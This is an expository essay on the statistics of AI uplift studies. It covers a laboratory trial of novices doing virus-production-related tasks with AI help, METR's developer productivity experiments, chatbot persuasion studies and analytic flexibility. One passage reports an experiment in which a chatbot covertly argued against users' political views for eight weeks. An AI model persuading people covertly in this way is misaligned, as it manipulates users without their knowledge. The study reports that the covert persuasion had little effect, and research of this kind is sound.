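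A more important qualification is that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. To some extent, then, the trial measured how well people passed on the models' answers. That is still uplift, since the novices could not have found those answers otherwise, but it is little evidence about tasks that require further work after finding a correct answer.

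### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The 76 people in the internet arm could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The tasks modelled stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials, and participants had to find their own methods. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

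Before participants began, the team recorded its design, hypothesis and planned test on AsPredicted, a public registration site. An independent statistician assigned people to arms using a public source of random numbers. The investigators and analysts did not know who was in which arm. Only two coordinators did, and they took no part in assessment or analysis. The team registered a fuller statistical plan after the trial had started but before the analysts learned who was in which arm.

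The team made several changes between registration and unblinding. On the second day it let people move on from the pipetting warm-up with a less accurate result, and before anyone had submitted a DNA sample it lowered the amount of DNA required. Two other changes matter more. The team replaced the original statistical test, which relied on an approximation that fails when successes are few, with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly. The two arms had almost equal numbers of successes, so this could not have changed the conclusion. After data collection had ended, the team also lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level. Hong and colleagues explain that participants had received too little DNA to reach the first threshold, and that they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. The analysts were still blind,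 so they could not pick a threshold that favoured one arm, but the change does alter what counts as success on part of the primary outcome.

The team planned for 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The observed rates were lower, with 5 of 76 people succeeding in the internet arm (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the AI arm (5.2%; P = 0.759). At the observed internet success rate, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The planned AI success rate was about 2.15 times the internet rate. If AI had raised success by the same ratio from 6.6%, the AI arm would have reached 14%, and the trial would have detected that difference less than half the time.

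The planners also misjudged which task AI would help with most. They assumed it would raise the success rate by 27 percentage points in DNA assembly and 5 points in cell culture. In the trial, 16% of participants succeeded at DNA assembly with AI and 18% without it, while the AI arm's success rate in cell culture was 14 points higher.

Despite the null result, the 95% interval for the uplift ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, makes a fivefold uplift very unlikely for novices like these using mid-2025 models for eight weeks, though a doubling remains possible. Two more successes would have put the AI arm ahead, and Active Site notes in its own summary that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

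The clearest difference was in cell culture. Among all participants, 53 of 77 succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it (P = 0.059). Among the 128 regular attenders, who came to at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025). The second result is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the uplift ratio barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.28. The analysis of regular attenders excludes 25 people, only four of whom had succeeded. Excluding people for what they did after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the numbers excluded here were similar, 13 from the AI arm and 12 from the other.

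Both P-values are one-sided, as the team had registered, so they test only for differences in favour of AI. Two-sided values would be about 0.1 and 0.05. Cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing all four, reasoning that each task requires a distinct skill. If AI had no effect on any of four independent tasks, at least one would reach significance up to 19% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected results in safety research, where strict corrections can cause researchers to miss a real danger. The cell-culture result would not be significant after a strict correction, but it is a good reason to test that task again.

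After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which let the estimate for each task draw on the others. The estimated uplift ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. Because this analysis was unplanned, it deserves less weight than a registered one, but the team chose the model for how well it predicted data left out of the fitting, and three alternative models gave similar pooled estimates.

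The upper limit of 2.62 applies to one task, and small gains can multiply over a series of tasks. If AI independently raised success by a factor of 1.4 at each of three stages, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. The model's estimate for the core tasks was much lower, at 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). But a longer project would have more stages than this trial, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which Active Site did for its participants.

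AI users were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people pass through successive steps. If a few more people in one arm start a task, that arm will tend to stay ahead at each later step.

### What the transcripts added

Some commentators took the result as evidence that the main barrier for novices is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn only by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), using the AI arm's chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

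DNA assembly begins with choosing the right DNA parts from a set, which requires only a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and since only 12 went on to succeed, laboratory skill seemed to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several parts, including wrong ones, and according to their notebooks, they often used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 33 people had the right parts, and 29 of those also had the right method. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage rises from 12 of 56 (21%) to 12 of 29 (41%).

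This weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation but doesn't rule it out, since more than half of those 29 people still failed. The 41% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%, and it may be too high for novices in general because people who chose the right parts may have been more careful or able than the others. Showing that bad advice held back the AI arm relative to the internet arm would also require knowing how often internet users chose the wrong parts. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates, but the notebooks showed that this measure is misleading.

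Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people had used the right parts and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed DNA assembly, compared with 18% of the internet arm. The uplift ratio would be about 1.8, and a repeat trial of the same size would detect it only about 60% of the time. This calculation leaves out any help that better advice might give at the bench.

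### Why the computer and laboratory trials disagree

Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16, while the counts for Active Site's primary outcome give 0.78. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a gap at least this wide would appear only about 2% of the time if the true odds ratio were the same in both trials. Using Active Site's pooled estimate instead gives a similar figure. Chance could still explain part of the gap, because the laboratory trial's interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit.

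Participants in both trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between models explain little of any difference in their results. Models matter more when comparing these trials with RAND's, which used chatbots about two years older, or when predicting the results of a repeat with current models.

The remaining possible explanations are differences in the tasks and the participants. In the computer trial, a model could often supply the whole answer. Laboratory participants had to carry out the advice by hand over several stages, and a mistake at any stage could undo the work done in the others. Participants in both laboratory arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique mattered more than reading about it.

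One result within the computer trial supports this explanation. On a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the AI advantage disappeared. The average score was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. AI helps less when the control group already has the information it needs. However, they accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this comparison is harder to interpret than the others.

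The DNA work shows that results also depend on the users. In a coding task about DNA fragments, Zhang's participants averaged 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. In a broadly similar step, nearly half of the Active Site participants who requested materials chose the wrong parts. Zhang's participants for that task could program, while many of Active Site's wrote prompts that the models of the time handled badly. The difference between computer and laboratory work would not explain this, since both steps took place on a computer.

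A longer trial may also reduce the difference between arms. In the Active Site trial, AI users succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than internet users, but the internet arm had eight weeks to catch up. A two-week trial might have shown a larger uplift ratio for that task. Whether speed or final success matters more depends on the threat, since a six-day delay may matter more to an attacker who fears discovery than to a patient one.

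### Studying mechanisms instead of significance

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift researchers should focus less on statistical significance and more on how AI changes what people do. Their own trial was too small for significance to be a realistic goal. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed the procedure. After two attempts, the totals were four and three, according to the table of individual results. A laboratory test then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. The uplift ratio is 3, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the outcome used, and none of the differences is close to significant. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

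They think people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift. They recommend dividing a procedure into segments, having everyone attempt each segment even after failing an earlier one, and recording every type of mistake. They also consider observing how people use the AI as important as measuring the success rate. In preparatory sessions, for instance, they noticed that an AI system with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed that problem, and knowing about it could help a developer decide what assistance to restrict.

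Small samples are good at finding common problems. If half of all users run into a difficulty, a group of five will include at least one such user 97% of the time. The transcript analysis of the Active Site trial also supports studying mechanisms. The significance test showed only that the arms did not clearly differ, while the transcripts revealed a specific failure and a reason to expect more uplift from later models.

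Most claims about mechanisms are also claims about frequency. Saying that AI causes a certain mistake means that people with AI make it more often than people without it, so testing the claim requires comparing the trial's arms. Variation between people makes that comparison harder, but it affects observations just as much, because what five volunteers do may be peculiar to those five. Random assignment and larger samples are the usual remedy for both. Findings about mechanisms can also depend on analysts' choices. The number of Active Site participants counted as choosing the wrong parts rose from 4 to 27 when Rodriguez and colleagues changed the definition, months after the trial's results were public. The new definition is better because it reflects what people used, but a future trial should fix such definitions in advance.

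Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators and designers do not use uplift studies to make go or no-go decisions. But Anthropic used its trials when choosing safeguards for Opus 4 and set levels in advance for Mythos Preview, which suggests otherwise. A developer making such decisions needs an estimate, with its uncertainty, of how much the model helps, and a description of users' mistakes can't replace that.

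Their rule for sample size has a similar gap. They suggest making the AI group about as large as 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means about 100 people, which they chose so that researchers could observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success, and a 95% chance requires 299 people. They also treat one attempt each by 100 people as equivalent to 100 attempts by one person, even though one person might learn from each failure or repeat the same mistake.

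They also recommend using a test that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for improvement. Active Site's primary outcome met that standard, but almost nobody completed the core tasks with AI either, so the trial had little statistical power. Their advice to divide the work into segments is better. It gives researchers outcomes that a moderate share of people achieve, which are easier to compare statistically, and it shows where people fail. Romero-Severson and colleagues want large trials of this kind, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out which steps show uplift. Researchers could then build cheaper automated tests of those steps and apply them to each new model.

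## Small studies that larger or later ones followed

Laboratory trials of weapons-related tasks are slow and expensive, so few have been repeated closely enough to check the first result. Researchers have revisited three questions that are cheaper to study, sometimes with thousands of participants: whether AI makes programmers faster, how well chatbots persuade people, and whether relying on a chatbot weakens a person's thinking. A later result can differ from an earlier one by chance, or because the later study used a different task, different people or a different AI model.

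### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, times programmers because faster programming could accelerate AI research. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. For AI help, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

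The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists had predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The trial is much stronger evidence against these forecasts than for a slowdown, because its estimate is only about two standard errors from no effect but more than five from the developers' own forecast.

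The study included only 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks. Testing each developer under both conditions controlled for most differences in general speed, and having many tasks averaged out differences in difficulty. But AI may help some developers more than others, and more tasks from the same 16 people wouldn't show how it affects everyone else.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. The published interval implies a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Suppose all of that error came from variation between tasks, and that the true effect of AI also varied between developers with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average effect for 16 randomly chosen developers would then typically differ from the average for all developers by 20/√16, or 5 points. The combined error would be √(8² + 5²), or about 9 points. If the same 16 developers did ten times as many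 tasks, it would fall only to 5.6 points, and no number of additional tasks could bring it below 5. Ten times as many developers doing 15 tasks each would reduce it to 3.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that METR began in August 2025. The experiment included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

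| Experiment | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results is significantly different from zero. Some people still reported the 18% as a proven productivity gain, a misreading that *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrected. The change since the first trial is clearer than either new result. If the effect of AI had stayed the same, a gap from the first trial as large as the one observed would appear only about 2% of the time for the returning developers and about 3% for the new ones. The difference between returning and new developers could easily be chance.

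METR (2026) considered its new data unreliable because AI had become too popular for the design to work. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

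Most of these problems probably made the estimated speed-up too low. The missing developers and tasks are the ones for which people expected AI to help most, so METR believes the true speed-up was larger. How much larger depends on assumptions about unobserved people and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and gets figures between 5% and 25% depending on the context, with some assumptions chosen to favour AI.

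Chance is thus a poor explanation for the change from slower to apparently faster. A different population can't fully explain it, since the returning developers had taken part in the first trial. Better models are the most obvious possible explanation, and Becker and colleagues had written in 2025 that more reliable systems might speed up these developers. But the returning developers also had months of practice and were choosing different tasks to suit the new agents. METR did not give anyone the early-2025 tools again, so its second experiment cannot show whether the original slowdown was real, exaggerated or a false positive.

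A fixed task avoids much of the selection because participants cannot hold back tasks. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (gives an existing model further training). METR randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

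The pilot's 1.8 cannot be compared with the 19% from 2025, because the pilot compared two AI models and had no arm without AI. It also has the opposite weakness to the first trial, since it tested only one task. Recruiting more participants would make the result more precise for that task, but would not show whether Fable 5 has the same advantage on other tasks. Making a program run faster gives an AI agent a number to improve, and much research has no such number.

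METR has also used surveys and company data. It asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt these answers, including its 2025 trial, in which developers who had just finished the work misjudged even the direction of the effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. This estimate is closer to what safety researchers want to know than the speed of open-source programmers is. But the assessment had no control group, and the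 published version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it.

### Does personal information make a chatbot more persuasive?

A small experiment seemed to show that a chatbot becomes much more persuasive when it has personal information about its opponent. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) had Americans debate a topic online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, one debater received facts about the other, such as age, education and political affiliation. Most conditions had 150 debates. When GPT-4 had this information, its opponents had 81.7% higher odds of moving toward its view than people who debated another human had of moving toward their opponent's. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, which was not significant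 (p = 0.31). The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had 900 participants and almost the same main result, 81.2%.

That figure combines two differences, because it compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The article originally reported this difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error and that the correct p-value is 0.07. The personal information raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The correction did not change the headline figure. The error stood for more than a year, even though the experiment had been preregistered.

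Larger experiments have found much smaller effects from personalization. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that single political messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. Critics warned against taking this as proof that personalization fails. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, because they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then tested three ways of personalizing full conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using 19 models and 76,977 British adults. Some versions used the person's own explanation of their opinion as well as demographic facts. Personalization added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64),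 and no single method added more than 1 point. Leading models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points in total, so personalization contributed about a twentieth.

The later estimate is smaller than the earlier one, but the difference could be due to chance. The two results are on different scales, but multiplying the logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 gives an approximate d. The 48.7% from the debates becomes a d of about 0.22. The 0.43 points becomes about 0.03 if opinions after the conversation have a standard deviation of 15 points among people who started with the same view, and less if they vary more. The later estimate is then about one seventh of the earlier one. But the interval for the debates runs from just below zero to 0.45, which includes 0.03. Even if personalization had the same small effect in both studies, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in nine.

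So chance is enough to explain the change, especially as small studies tend to get more attention when their estimates are high. Other explanations are possible. A timed debate in which people argue an assigned side differs from a free conversation about their own opinion, and Americans may respond differently from Britons. The models also changed, from a 2023 version of GPT-4 to systems released up to 2025, but one would expect newer models to make better use of personal information. The change in models could explain the result only if newer models had become so persuasive in general that tailoring added little, which would need testing.

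### Chatbots against human persuaders

The same debates were also misleading in the other direction, on a different question. GPT-4 without personal information had no significant advantage over a human opponent, but the p-value of 0.31 implies an interval from roughly 16% lower odds to 76% higher. The experiment therefore could not rule out a large advantage, though a hurried reader might have concluded that chatbots argue about as well as people.

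*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later reported four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Like METR's study, this one has many observations from few individuals, because each canvasser talked to dozens of people, but that matters less here. The researchers' pooled estimate is that persuaders' true ability varied within a group by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If canvassers varied equally little, using only 19 of them would add less than 0.2 points to the standard error. All the canvassers came from one company, though, and more conversations would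 not show how other professionals would do.

Better models probably explain part of the difference from the 2024 debates, and the format might explain some of it too. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, its advantage over debaters who had been coached to beat it disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Salvi's debates had three timed stages, which may have limited GPT-4 in a similar way. The overview *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled seven earlier studies and found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. Most of the variation between those studies came from the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

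These effects are large just after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). This does not conflict with their 2025 experiments, where between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month, since that follow-up came much sooner.

Outside such experiments, few people talk to a chatbot that is openly trying to change their mind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary use. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation,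 which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much.

The open conversation again produced a large effect, as it had in the earlier experiments, so this was not a failed replication. The hidden persuasion was a different treatment, and probably a weaker one, partly because people seldom raised the topic. Velez and colleagues tested both in one experiment with people from the same pool, so differences in population or period cannot explain the gap. With 3,160 people in three equal arms, the study could also rule out an effect of hidden persuasion larger than about 0.12. Whether that is reassuring depends on how small an effect would matter. The estimated shift was equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, which could decide a close election if it lasted and all went in one direction.

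### Essay writers and their brain activity

The third case is an early study with no good replication. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. According to the summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and remained less engaged when they later wrote without the tool. Kosmyna and colleagues called this cognitive debt, and headlines warned that ChatGPT might be eroding critical thinking.

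People who hand over part of a task would be expected to work less hard at it, so weak connectivity while using ChatGPT does not support such a warning. A lasting harm would have to show up when people write unaided after using ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues tested this only in the last session, which 18 people attended. Former ChatGPT users wrote without tools, while people who had written unaided received ChatGPT, so only about nine people provided evidence of a lasting effect. Comparing those nine with the earlier unaided work of 18 others would give 80% power only to detect effects of about d = 1.2 or more, far larger than most in psychology. Two thirds of the participants did not attend the last session, and those who did may have differed from the rest.

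Summaries tend to omit this detail. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, mentions the lingering effects and gives the sample size as 54. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praised the original work in their published critique, *Comment on*, but argued for a more conservative interpretation of its results.

The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, whereas the people who had written unaided from the start had practised over several sessions. A gap between the former users and that group's later unaided sessions could therefore reflect missed practice rather than damage. A repeat could test this by having everyone write unaided in the last session and adding a group who had written no essays before it. If the former ChatGPT users did worse than the added group, the tool would have left them worse off than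 doing nothing. If they did about the same, they would only have failed to improve, which might still worry a teacher. Detecting d = 0.5 in the last session would take about 64 people per group, and if again only a third came back, researchers would have to recruit about 190 per group.

Much larger datasets exist, but they cover other questions. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This makes it more plausible that heavy use harms learning, but it provides little evidence about brain connectivity or essay writing. Because nobody assigned ChatGPT at random, other changes over those ten years may have contributed. As with METR's tasks, the 3.2 million interactions come from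 far fewer students.

If a proper replication found no lasting effect, chance would be the first explanation to consider for the original result, because so few people attended the last session. If the tutoring analysis had found no harm, we would have learned almost nothing about the essay study, because the two differed in task, participants and outcome.

### When the model has changed

Chatbot experiments can be harder to repeat than questionnaire studies because the company may have withdrawn the chatbot or changed it without changing its name. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved opinion 3.5 points further, a difference eight times the effect of personalization. A team that repeated a study of "GPT-4o" seven months later could therefore have found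 a markedly different effect even with identical participants, instructions and topics.

An AI researcher can therefore blame any failed replication on a change of model, much as psychologists once blamed unidentified conditions. This explanation is more credible if someone proposed it before the new result and it predicts the direction of the change. Becker and colleagues' 2025 suggestion that better systems might speed up the developers they studied meets both criteria. A claim that better models made personalization less effective would be weaker, because no one proposed it beforehand and it would not have predicted the direction of the change.

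The surest check is to test the old and new models in the same trial. If an early study found that a chatbot doubled the success rate on some task, and a later study found no effect with a newer chatbot, a third team could randomly assign people to the old chatbot, the new one or none. If the old chatbot doubled success again and the new one had no effect, the difference between the models would explain the disagreement. If neither helped, the cause would be chance or some change in the people, the task or the tools available to the control group. Because both chatbots share a control group, the trial needs only 50% more people than a trial of one chatbot, provided the difference between the chatbots is as large as the effect the trial was designed to detect. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more people.

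Repeating a study with the same model requires that model to still be available. Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, can be stored and run again years later. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments used several, including versions of Meta's Llama, so another team could in principle test the same systems on new participants. For closed models, only the developer can keep old versions running. Researchers can at least record the exact version, the instructions given to it and the dates of use. Salvi's debates, for example, used the version of GPT-4 labelled gpt-4-0613, which is more specific than "ChatGPT", a name that could refer to dozens of versions.

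Even if researchers keep the old model, its users will have grown more used to AI since the first study. If too few of them will work without AI to form a control group, researchers can compare each new model with the previous one and multiply the results. A model 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor, which was itself 1.5 times as fast as the one before, would be 2.7 times as fast as the oldest. But each comparison adds error. If each is uncertain by 15%, the result of multiplying four together is uncertain by about 30%, assuming people still do the task the way they did at the start.

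## How the choice of analysis changes the finding

Two researchers can reach different findings from the same data. They have to decide which outcome to test, whom to exclude and what to adjust for, and usually more than one choice is defensible. For example, Active Site's cell-culture result was significant among regular attenders but not among all participants.

### Four common choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much flexibility in analysis can distort results. They simulated 15,000 experiments in which the treatment had no effect, each starting with 20 people per condition. Every significant result was therefore a false positive, and a single planned test would have produced one 5% of the time. They then tried some of the choices researchers commonly make and counted how often at least one of the possible analyses gave a p-value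 below 0.05.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per condition if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
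| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

An uplift researcher has the same options. Graders may score plans for both accuracy and completeness, the team may recruit more volunteers when the first result narrowly misses significance, and it may test two chatbots against the internet and report only one. Each choice alone raises the risk of a false positive modestly, but together they allow many analyses of one experiment. Three versions of the outcome, two stopping points, three statistical models and four ways of comparing the conditions give 72. A stricter threshold does not fully solve the problem, since the combined false-positive rate was still 21.5% when only p-values below 0.01 counted.

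Repeatedly testing the results during data collection can produce many false positives even without the other choices. When no effect exists, a researcher who starts with 10 people per condition, tests again after adding each person per condition, and stops at significance or at 50 will still get a significant result 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

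To show how this looks in print, they ran a real experiment and reported that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's date of birth, so the difference was chance. They first described the study as having 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for father's age. In the full description, they disclosed that they had used 34 students, three songs and about a dozen questions, and had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

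The 61% figure shows how easily false positives can arise, but is little evidence of how many psychologists have published. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many later articles cited the paper as a sign that the actual rate of published false positives is high. That rate also depends on how often researchers test effects that do not exist and how many of these choices they use.

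Honest researchers can bias their own findings because it is unclear which analysis is best and they usually want a particular answer. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 articles in one journal to see how researchers dealt with reaction times that seemed too fast to be genuine. Some dropped the fastest 2.5% of responses, while others dropped responses below a cutoff of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each rule is reasonable, so a researcher can choose the one that gives a significant result and sincerely believe it is the best.

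The data can influence a researcher's choice of analysis even when the researcher runs only one. Suppose someone looks through the data from an uplift study, sees that three people in the AI arm never opened the chatbot and did badly, and excludes them. The exclusion has a sensible justification, but the same researcher might have kept those three people if they had done well. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions. By 2018, in *False-Positive Citations*, they put most weight on preregistration.

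### Many teams, one data set

Analysts with nothing to gain from the answer also disagree, so wishful thinking is not the whole problem. Several projects have tested this by giving many teams the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, using records of 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight difference in the opposite direction, to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant effect. Differences in the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their colleagues' ratings of the quality of their work did not readily explain the spread.

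A larger project produced even less agreement. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the design choices the organisers recorded explained very little of the variation.

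Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that these teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The data contained different measures of immigration and six measures of support for policies as different as pensions and housing, and there is no reason why immigration should affect all of them equally. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that social scientists commonly start with a hypothesis this loosely worded and some data that seem suitable. Both points are right, and together they suggest that asking a more specific question would partly solve the problem. "Does AI help people plan an attack?" is as loose as the immigration question, while "Does AI raise the average accuracy score of experts on these five tasks?" leaves far fewer ways for analysts to diverge.

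Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that the teams' views on immigration policy predicted their results. A reanalysis, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found that the association depended on miscoding four teams whose data contradicted it. Nobody yet has a good explanation of why these teams disagreed, so nobody can correct for the disagreement by choosing analysts with particular political views.

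Brain imaging gives a more mixed picture. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same scans, and no two teams processed the data in the same way. According to the commentary *The Failure of Blobology*, 84% of teams said yes to one hypothesis and about 6% said yes to others, so most teams agreed on those. For several more, between 22% and 37% said yes, so the finding would have depended heavily on which team did the analysis. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a later project with a different scanning method, in which at least 80% of the 38 teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses.

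The organisers of such projects may have picked questions they expected to cause disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by drawing a random sample of 100 published studies and having at least five analysts reanalyse the data behind one claim from each. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. The reanalyses matched the original effect size much less often, with only 34% of estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of it and 57% within 0.20. If a safety team would act on an uplift of d = 0.5, a difference of more than 0.20 between two competent analysts could easily change its decision.

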